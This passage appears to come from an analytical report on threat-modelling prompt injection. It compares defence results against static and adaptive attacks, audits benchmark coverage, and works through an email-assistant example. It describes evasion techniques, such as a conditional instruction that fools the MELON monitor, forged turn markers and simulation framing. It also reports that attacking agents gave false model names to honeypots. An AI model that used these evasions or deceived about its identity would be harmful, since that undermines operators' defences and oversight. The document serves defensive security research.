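| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text with special delimiters | Search | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Search | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by optimisation | Reinforcement learning; gradient | 98%; 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
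| StruQ | Trains the model against injections | Reinforcement learning | Succeeded in every case tested |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model against injections | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detect suspicious text | Search | Above 90% each |
| PIGuard | Detects suspicious text | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input distracts a model from repeating a secret key | Reinforcement learning | Bypassed in every case |
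| MELON | Runs the agent again with a harmless request and compares its actions | Search | 76%; 95% with knowledge of the defence |

The rates can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues generally followed each original paper's test procedure, and the benchmarks differed. Static and adaptive attacks are easiest to compare when both were run on the same benchmark. On AgentDojo, the benchmark's own attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. Meta-SecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, but the search program succeeded 96% of the time.

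The experiment doesn't show how much of that increase comes from execution, because the adaptive attacker also had feedback, a bigger budget and the freedom to change technique. But one successful attack on Prompt Sandwiching suggests that a new technique wasn't always necessary. It presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request does little against this, because the model treats the attacker's task as part of that request. One of AgentDojo's standard templates also asks the model to do something else first, so the search seems to have found a better version of an idea already in the static set, although the successful attack also imitated an access-control notice.

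Nasr and colleagues also found no measurable difference in the types of attack that succeeded with and without the prompt-based defences. If Spotlighting had blocked one technique, successful attackers should have moved to others, so it seems to have blocked only particular wordings. This may be because its delimiters show which text to trust, but it relies on the model alone not to act on the rest.

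Against MELON, by contrast, the attacker did need another technique. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless one to summarise the tools' output, and flags an injection if the agent repeats any of its earlier tool calls. Without any information about this defence, the search reached a 76% success rate by finding texts that happened to work only in the original run. Given full details of MELON, it soon found a conditional instruction that told the model to ignore the attack if it was summarising, and success rose to 95%. The search procedure was similar in both tests, so knowing how the defence worked appears to have added about 19 percentage points.

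Human attackers also broke these defences. They produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching, 69 on MELON, and 123 on the detectors in their strictest setting. The number of attempts isn't given, so these counts can't be compared with the automated rates. On a shared subset of scenarios and defences, the participants collectively succeeded in every case and the search program succeeded in 69%.

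A shop might object that few of its attackers have a research laboratory's search program. Nasr and colleagues deliberately ignored how much effort an attack took, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. They follow a tradition in computer security of assuming that the attacker knows the design and has ample resources. They also accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers.

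A low success rate on a static set therefore still indicates how well a defence stops people who copy published attacks, but it is a mistake to present it as the defence's robustness. The adaptive result shows that a capable attacker can get through, but not how often one will try. Buyers can judge a defence better when the developer reports both results, along with the attacker's budget and knowledge of the defence.

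Attackers also got through in later tests. One of the twelve defences, Meta-SecAlign, failed completely against the agent-designed search in the *Claudini* experiments of 2026. The same year, Anthropic tested a newer defence, probes, which made each attempt much less likely to succeed but did not stop an attacker who could make 200 attempts. Damianakis and Psounis describe broad agreement that prompt injection can be contained but not solved. They add that OpenAI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre have said so publicly since late 2025.

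### Techniques that the benchmarks leave out

A second weakness of a static set is that it may contain only a few techniques. Damianakis and Psounis count a class as covered when at least 5% of a benchmark's templates use it. By that measure, four common benchmarks for testing AI agent defences each cover between two and four of the six classes. The table shows the percentage of templates that use each class. The fifth row pools all the curated benchmarks, and the last row covers the LLMail-Inject competition.

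| Source | Templates | Instruction manipulation | Structural spoofing | Obfuscation | Social engineering | Scenario framing | Output coercion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASB | 2,000 | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| InjecAgent | 105 | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AgentDojo | 36 | 100 | 94 | 8 | 89 | 0 | 0 |
| AgentDyn | 11 | 100 | 82 | 9 | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| All curated benchmarks | 4,663 | 99 | 35 | 5 | 29 | 14 | 8 |
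| LLMail-Inject sample | 4,000 | 99 | 76 | 69 | 67 | 4 | 12 |

None of the four agent benchmarks contains a template with a fictional scenario. Some of the classes they do cover have very few templates. The 8% for obfuscation in AgentDojo amounts to three templates, and the 9% in AgentDyn to one. A defence developed without any encoded instructions could still do well on all four benchmarks.

Contestants in LLMail-Inject attacked a simulated email assistant protected by classifiers, Spotlighting, a check for drift from the task and a language model acting as judge. They used obfuscation in 69% of the sampled templates, compared with 5% in the curated sets. Much of the curated data comes from ASB, which has no obfuscation, but leaving it out raises the curated figure only to about 9%.

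Damianakis and Psounis conclude that attackers who face a live defence favour the classes that benchmarks neglect. Obfuscation fits this conclusion, but scenario framing, which the agent benchmarks omit, was even rarer in the competition than in the curated data. The comparison also doesn't show that adapting to a defence caused the difference. The contestants could revise their attempts, but they also had a different task from most of the curated attacks and used email as their channel, and any of these could have contributed. People attacking an undefended email assistant might have used obfuscation just as often.

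The competition's data could help settle this. The competition had several levels of defence, which Damianakis and Psounis pooled. If contestants used more obfuscation against the stronger defences in the same scenario, the difference could not be due to the task or the channel.

The 69% figure is also based on what contestants tried, whether or not it worked. Across LLMail-Inject and another competition, only about 2% of distinct submissions achieved their goal. A benchmark designer who copied the competition's mix of techniques might therefore be copying many failed attacks. The case for including more obfuscation is that attackers do use it, so defences should be tested against it.

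Damianakis and Psounis recommend that every benchmark publish its row of this table, include several distinct templates for each class, and add attacks that people or programs developed against a live defence. The last recommendation matters because a fixed set can cover all six classes and still contain only attacks that the defence's developers have already seen.

### Covered cells and weak attacks

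*Talk is (Not) Cheap* audits three main benchmarks by using their documentation to place them in its matrix of four targets and six techniques. HarmBench, which has 18 attack methods and 510 harmful behaviours, covers up to four cells, all about getting past safety training. InjecAgent, with 1,054 cases, and AgentDojo, with 629, cover indirect injection used to hijack tools or steal information.

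HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo together cover at most 6 of the 24 cells, or 4 without the two that HarmBench covers only partially. According to the audit's text, the three benchmarks have no cells in common, but in its table InjecAgent and AgentDojo occupy the same two. AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT add no further cells.

The figure of 25% overstates the gap in some ways and understates it in others. The covered cells include the ones researchers study most, so they hold about 80% of the attack types in the taxonomy. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* reasonably rejects that measure because it confuses research attention with importance. For example, no benchmark in the audit covers attacks meant to disrupt a service, although published attacks of this kind can make a model generate 46 times as many tokens, at the operator's expense. But counting cells gives them all equal weight, including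 the five for which the taxonomy contains no attacks.

The matrix also has no axis for execution, so a cell counts as covered whether a benchmark replays one fixed text or runs a search with thousands of queries. AgentDojo covers the cell for hijacking tools through indirect injection. Static attacks on that benchmark succeeded against Meta-SecAlign 2% of the time, but when Nasr and colleagues used a search program on the same benchmark, the success rate was 96%. The cell counts as covered in both cases, so someone planning research from the audit would have had no reason to look there again.

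Splitting each cell by the four execution modes would give 96 cells, far more than any benchmark could fill. It would be easier to record, for each covered cell, the strongest attack anyone has run there, with its mode and budget. The audit's empty cells would stay empty, but readers could see which covered cells had been tested only with a fixed list.

### A field for automation in vulnerability management

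People who manage ordinary software flaws already record something close to execution. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is a standard for rating the severity of flaws from 0 to 10. Its fourth version, released in 2023, has an optional field called "Automatable". According to CERT/CC's *Automatable (CVSS)*, this field records whether an attacker can automate exploitation across multiple targets.

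The same field appears in Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which uses a decision tree to determine how urgently an organisation should act. CERT/CC's *Automatable (SSVC)* breaks the attack into four steps: finding vulnerable systems, preparing the exploit, delivering it and making it work. The analyst answers yes only if attackers can reliably automate all four. The answer is no if the analyst can't sketch a plausible way to automate them, for instance because each target needs human attention or common network defences block delivery.

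Whether attackers can automate the exploitation of a flaw can change what an organisation does under SSVC, but in CVSS it is a supplemental metric, which does not modify the final score, according to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*.

A directive that the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued to federal agencies in June 2026 shows the effect clearly. It sets deadlines for fixing flaws based on four yes-or-no questions, and agencies must follow them from 7 December. One question is about automation. The others are whether attackers are known to exploit the flaw, whether outsiders can reach the system over a public network, and whether the flaw gives total rather than partial control. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists the deadline for each of the 16 combinations of answers.

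In a hypothetical case, flaws A and B are both on systems that outsiders can't reach, and neither is on CISA's list of known exploited flaws. Flaw A gives an attacker total control of the software, and flaw B gives only partial control.

| Flaws that attackers can automate | Deadline for A | Deadline for B | Fixed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Next major upgrade | Next major upgrade | No difference |
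| Only A | 60 days | Next major upgrade | A |
| Only B | Next major upgrade | 60 days | B |
| Both | 60 days | 60 days | No difference |

If only B is automatable, the agency fixes the less damaging flaw first, unless A's system is due for an upgrade within 60 days. A flaw can count as automatable even on a system that attackers can't reach directly, because the automation field describes the flaw wherever it occurs, while the exposure field describes one particular machine. An attacker who gets into the network by another route could still use the automated exploit.

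On systems that face the internet, the field changes the deadlines more but can't put B ahead of A. It shortens A's deadline from 14 days to 3 and B's from 60 days to 14, so an automatable B has the same deadline as a non-automatable A. The three-day deadline is meant to be rare. CyberScoop reported that at one large agency CISA analysed, 1% of flaws fell under it and 60% could wait for the next upgrade.

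"Automatable" describes what attackers could do with a flaw, whereas execution mode describes how someone carried out a particular attack. Whether a flaw is automatable is harder to judge for a language model, because the same text may work once in a hundred attempts. An analyst who judged the auditor story by a single message would call it unreliable, but one who judged it by the overnight program, which gets at least one address 95% of the time, would call it reliable.

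SSVC's impact field has a similar problem. A small random chance of total control counts as partial control, and CISA (2022) explains that "small" here means the attacker can't reasonably make enough attempts to succeed. A program that makes those attempts with little effort could therefore change both answers. That would cut the deadline from 60 days to 3 for an internet-facing flaw that isn't on the list.

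The field is useful only if some flaws get a "yes" and others a "no". FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for US government use, has told providers to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless there is evidence that they can't. This default is cautious, because a wrong "no" could leave a dangerous flaw open for weeks. But if nearly every flaw gets a "yes", the answer stops affecting the order of repairs, which then depends on the other three questions.

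## The case for separate axes in a threat model

A threat model should list technique and execution mode separately if four premises hold:

1. An attacker can run one technique in several modes.
2. The mode changes how often the attack succeeds, what it costs or how many targets it reaches.
3. Some defences work against techniques and others against modes.
4. People can record both reliably.

The second premise would hold even if automation didn't improve any individual message, because a program can send more messages than a person can. The argument also doesn't require technique and mode to have independent effects. If they interact, that is another reason to record both.

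Chouldechova and colleagues already make a similar separation in their formal definitions. They define an attack instance as a transformation that alters a plain request, for instance by encoding it. A jailbreaking *method* is the process that constructs a set of transformations, using a practice system, some requests and a judge, so two different methods can construct the same transformation. But their threat model leaves such details to its "conditions" component, and researchers have to decide what to list there.

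### One technique in several modes

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay et al., 2025) describes a winning team that switched from manual to scripted mode during the competition while keeping the same technique, structural spoofing. The team first found by trial and error that an email could imitate the markers that separate speakers' turns. It then had a language model write new emails with the same structure and different wording, and about one in every 10 to 15 got through.

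Some combinations almost never occur, though. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 strings of 20 tokens, so nobody will find a working meaningless suffix by typing at random. Repeating GCG's 256,000 queries by hand, at one a minute, would take about 178 days of nonstop work. A defender who sees such a suffix can safely guess that an optimiser found it, so a second label adds little information.

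That cell is empty only for finding the suffix, since anyone can paste in a published one, as the students in Rome did. The argument holds as long as many techniques run in several modes, and false authority, fictional scenarios, encodings and forged system messages all do. A tester can skip any combination that is empty.

### Whether a defence can be broken, and how often

Controlled studies support the second premise, since feedback and better search raise success even with a fixed number of queries. The main objection to it comes from the worst-case tradition that Nasr and colleagues follow, in which researchers test only whether a capable attacker with ample resources can break a defence. On this view, a developer who lists weaker attackers in a threat model will be tempted to design for them. The objection is stronger because attacks come to need fewer resources over time, so a hobbyist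 may be able to carry out an attack that needed a laboratory a year earlier.

Whether a defence can be broken is a different question from how often it will be. A developer who wants to call a defence robust has to determine whether it can be broken. A company with a limited budget also has to determine how often that will happen, which depends on who attacks and with what resources, as well as on the defence.

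In a competition run by Abdelnabi and colleagues, teams attacked a simulated email assistant protected by three detectors. The first was a text classifier trained to recognise injections. The second, TaskTracker, checks a model's internal activity for signs that it has drifted from its task. The third was a language model prompted to flag injections.

| Detector | Teams that beat it | Average failed attempts before a team's first success |
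|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% | 89 |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 |
| Language model as judge | 32% | 506 |

The percentages are for one difficult level, in which the attacker had to steal a figure from another email. The averages cover all levels but include only the teams that eventually succeeded. The number of attempts also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 948 for the judge.

Teams broke all three detectors, so all three would fail a worst-case test. But successful teams needed almost six times as many attempts to break the judge as to break the classifier. Abdelnabi and colleagues point out that two defences could have the same team success rate but require different numbers of attempts, which matters for whether an attacker can practically automate the attack.

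Resources also matter in the worst-case tradition. Nasr and colleagues note that many real mechanisms are secure only because breaking them would take more computation than current technology can deliver. They contrast these with a defence that can be broken in a few days on ordinary hardware. The two cases differ in the budget an attacker needs, so even a worst-case threat model should state a budget, although it can set the execution mode to "any".

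The objection is most convincing when one successful attack would be catastrophic or could easily be copied. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. One participant wrote a family of nearly identical texts that presented the situation as a simulation with a control panel. These texts worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. If someone published them, casual attackers could use texts they could not have found themselves, and any estimate of how often each kind of attack succeeds would be out of date.

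Frequencies are also hard to estimate. Dziemian and colleagues found success rates between 0.5% and 8.5%, depending on the model, but warn that these are an upper bound and not real-world frequencies. The contestants could read the whole conversation and knew which action to trigger. Even so, at the lowest rate, 1,000 malicious emails would produce about five successes. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found over 12,000 injections, or roughly one in 100,000. The scan measured real-world frequency, but not how people produced the injections.

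### Defences that work on both axes

Filters and training mostly address techniques, while limits on attempts address execution, but many defences address both. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) examines monitors that group related queries over time instead of judging each separately. Such a monitor detects repetition, which is a matter of execution, but it also has to judge whether the content of each group is harmful, because ordinary users send similar requests too. The language model judge in LLMail-Inject examined one email at a time, yet it also increased the number of attempts that attackers needed.

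This overlap is a reason to describe a defence by its effect on both the chance of success per attempt and the number of attempts. Halving the auditor story's 1% chance per attempt would reduce the overnight program's success from 95% to 78%, and so would limiting the program to 150 attempts instead of 300. For the man who makes four attempts, halving the chance per attempt lowers his success from 3.9% to 2.0%, but the limit has no effect. The two defences therefore look equivalent in a threat model that includes only the overnight program.

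Defenders of ordinary networks already choose some defences by execution mode. A honeypot is a decoy system that attracts attackers so that defenders can study them or waste their time. *SoK: Honeypots & LLMs* (2025) suggests cheap static decoys for fixed scripts, decoys run by language models for AI agents, and full working environments for skilled people. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) gives one reason to treat scripts and agents differently. A script may keep attacking a decoy it has selected, whereas an agent can notice signs of deception and move on. This matching of decoys to attackers is partly conjecture, but it sorts attackers by how they execute an attack rather than by the weakness they exploit.

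### What an operator can observe

Annotators can label an attack's technique from its text with fairly good agreement, but they often can't tell from the text how the attack was executed. Abdelnabi and colleagues describe their 208,095 distinct prompts as human-written, although at least one winning team had a language model write variants. A reader would have little basis for identifying those variants.

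Logs can help identify automated sessions. On Crucible, Mulla and colleagues looked for them using the number of requests, the regularity of their timing and the variety of IP addresses. The evidence was still ambiguous, and the two language models that reviewed the sessions classified at least 301 of them differently. Mulla and colleagues acknowledge that they probably mislabelled some people who worked at a regular pace. Crucible offered both a chat page and a programming interface, so recording which one each request used would provide another clue, though not a conclusive one, because a person can use a programming interface by hand and a program can operate a web page.

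Logs have other limits. An attack sent as a single message has no pattern over time to analyse. An attacker who searches for a working attack on a private copy of the target leaves no trace of that search in the victim's logs. Finding an attacker who spreads attempts across accounts requires comparing all users' traffic. In an indirect injection, the attacker may never contact the service.

A defender can collect more evidence by setting up decoys. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy services for AI agents that break into computer systems. The decoys released credentials only after the agent had named its model or written a justification for the request. Some also tested how the agent's harness, the software that carries out its actions, handled slow responses or hid passwords. The researchers identified the model correctly about 90% of the time from 15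 candidates, and the harness 92% of the time from four.

Agents gave at least one false model name in 32% of runs, but their writing style still helped identify them, even when they were told to conceal their identity. The method is less widely useful than these figures suggest because it needs purpose-built traps, and a shop, for example, could hardly ask customers to justify every question in writing. It also identifies only which agent is attacking, not whether the attacker is an agent, a script or a person.

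If an agent changes techniques during an attack, an annotator can still label each attempt. The technique field has to accept several values anyway, because Dziemian and colleagues found an average of four strategies per attempt.

The problem of observation mainly affects incident records. A threat model assumes an attacker in advance, such as "an agent with 10,000 attempts", so nobody has to detect what kind of attacker it is. A red team also knows how it produced its own attacks. The problem matters again when a company uses past incidents to estimate how common each kind of attacker is. Its incident log should allow "unknown" as an execution mode and keep the underlying facts, such as timestamps, accounts and attempt counts. The fourth premise holds for threat models and tests, but only partly for incidents.

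### Two rival designs

PIAtlas classifies attack texts only by how they are constructed. Damianakis and Psounis store everything else as metadata, including a text's delivery, its application and whether a person or an algorithm wrote it. Their threat model lets the attacker produce the text "by any manual or automated means". Two teams can therefore compare attack texts without knowing where they came from. A new delivery channel doesn't require a new class either, because the text it carries, such as an instruction hidden in a tool's description, can use a familiar construction.

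This design suits their collection of 444,498 attack texts but works less well for a threat model. "Human or algorithmic" puts a random script and an AI agent in the same category, and it has no clear place for a team that writes one email and has a model write the rest. Storing execution as metadata would work almost as well as giving it an axis if the metadata had defined values and someone always filled them in.

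HiddenLayer's APE taxonomy allows some mixing of axes. Lu argues that structure should be added "where it helps", and that a list of every possible prompt pattern would be too noisy for defenders to use. The June revision therefore stopped listing pictures made of text characters as a separate technique and turned several other entries into subtypes. An analyst with a suspicious prompt wants a recognisable name to look up. For that purpose, it hardly matters that "algorithmic attacks" are defined by the search used to find the prompt and "pretexting" by the lie the prompt contains.

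Mixing technique and delivery in one list becomes a problem when someone counts the entries or rates the risk of each one. A company could keep the practical list as an index and map each name to separate fields. GCG would map to "meaningless string" and "optimised", while PAIR would map to "optimised" with the technique left open.

### When detail costs more than it helps

Six classes of technique, four execution modes and the five surfaces in OWASP's list produce 6 × 4 × 5 = 120 cells. Using PIAtlas's 34 techniques instead of its six classes gives 680. Attacks also combine classes, and counting all 63 possible combinations of one or more classes would give 1,260 cells.

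Recording the three fields takes much less work than testing every cell. An annotator needs definitions for only 6 + 4 + 5 = 15 values. A tester who ran 100 attacks in each of the 120 cells would need 12,000 runs, and each success rate could still have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. A company with 200 recorded incidents would have fewer than two per cell on average. It makes sense to record the fields separately, test selected cells and pool the rest.

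Errors also accumulate across fields. If an annotator gets each of three fields right 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, all three are right 73% of the time. Adding fields for goal and access reduces that to 59%.

A distinction is worth keeping if it could change a decision. If the shop's chatbot can look up addresses only for logged-in customers, dividing social engineering into seven techniques won't affect whether the auditor story works. An operator deciding only where to set a message limit may just need to distinguish attackers who make a few attempts from those who make many.

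### A threat model for an email assistant

Suppose a company sells an assistant that reads a user's inbox, summarises it and sends emails on request. A text classifier screens incoming mail. The company is considering either replacing the classifier with a language model judge, which costs more per email, or requiring users to confirm any message to a new address. The company's first threat model is a flat list.

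| Attack | Risk | Planned response |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonating a manager | High | Language model judge |
| Forged system message | High | Language model judge |
| Encoded instructions | Medium | Decode text before screening |
| Optimised suffix | Low | Filter out improbable text |
| Automated attack | High | Limit emails per sender |
| Indirect prompt injection | High | Confirm messages to new addresses |

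If an attacker uses a search program to refine a request that supposedly comes from a manager, then sends it by email, the attack belongs in three rows of the list, each with a different response. The list also has only one risk rating for impersonation, whether the attacker is one person sending five emails by hand or a group with a research budget.

The second version uses separate fields to describe two attackers. Both want the assistant to send meeting notes to an outside address, a goal taken from an example that Damianakis and Psounis use.

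| Field | Casual user | Well-funded group |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Obtain private meeting notes | Obtain private meeting notes |
| Channel | Incoming email | Incoming email |
| Technique | Claimed authority | Any |
| How found | Manual | Agentic, on the group's own account |
| How run | Five emails, by hand | One fixed email to each of 1,000 mailboxes, scripted |
| Access | Sees only whether the notes arrive | Sees the assistant's replies on its own account |
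| Budget | One hour | 10,000 test emails and several weeks |

Now suppose 2,000 casual users and two well-funded groups attack each year. If every attempt is equally likely to work, the averages from LLMail-Inject correspond to about a 1.1% chance per attempt against the classifier and 0.2% against the judge. The chance that at least one of five emails works is then 5.4% against the classifier and 1.0% against the judge. Assume each group finds an email that beats the detector, and that this email then works in half the mailboxes. The one-half figure is consistent with Dziemian and colleagues' finding that successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time. Assume also that users reject 90% of malicious requests when the assistant asks for confirmation.

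| Defence | Leaks to casual users | Leaks to well-funded groups |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 109 | 1,000 |
| Language model judge | 20 | 1,000 |
| Text classifier and confirmation | 11 | 100 |

If the company faces only casual users, the judge is a reasonable choice because it prevents most of the leaks without interrupting anyone, and confirmation would prevent only nine more. If the company also faces the two groups, the judge leaves 1,020 leaks a year and confirmation leaves 111. The choice between them therefore depends on who the company faces, which the flat list has no place to record.

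These figures are rough. The casual column is probably too high, because the competition's teams knew how the defences worked and got feedback on every attempt. The other column assumes that every group succeeds in its search. If the groups did only as well as the teams on the difficult level, leaks to them would fall to about 600 with the classifier, 320 with the judge and 60 with confirmation. The judge would then be more useful, but the company would still choose confirmation. A combination of defences might stop the search, since nobody in the competition's second phase beat GPT-4o-mini when it had all the defences.

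The separate fields also change where the company looks for automated attacks. The flat list leads to a limit on emails per sender, but the group sends each victim only one. It makes its thousands of attempts on its own account, so the company should look for customers who repeatedly send themselves suspicious emails. The fields also change how the company tests its defenses. A fixed set of published attacks imitates the casual user fairly well, but simulating the group requires an adaptive attacker with a comparable budget.

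Other decisions stay the same whoever the attacker is. The company should still treat incoming email as untrusted and decode hidden text, and stolen meeting notes do the same damage whether a person or a program obtained them.

Separating technique from execution would also leave some gaps hidden. In one of Dziemian and colleagues' scenarios, a marketing email makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The assistant sends nothing, so confirming outgoing messages would not help against either attacker. The company would notice this gap only by adding another goal to the threat model.
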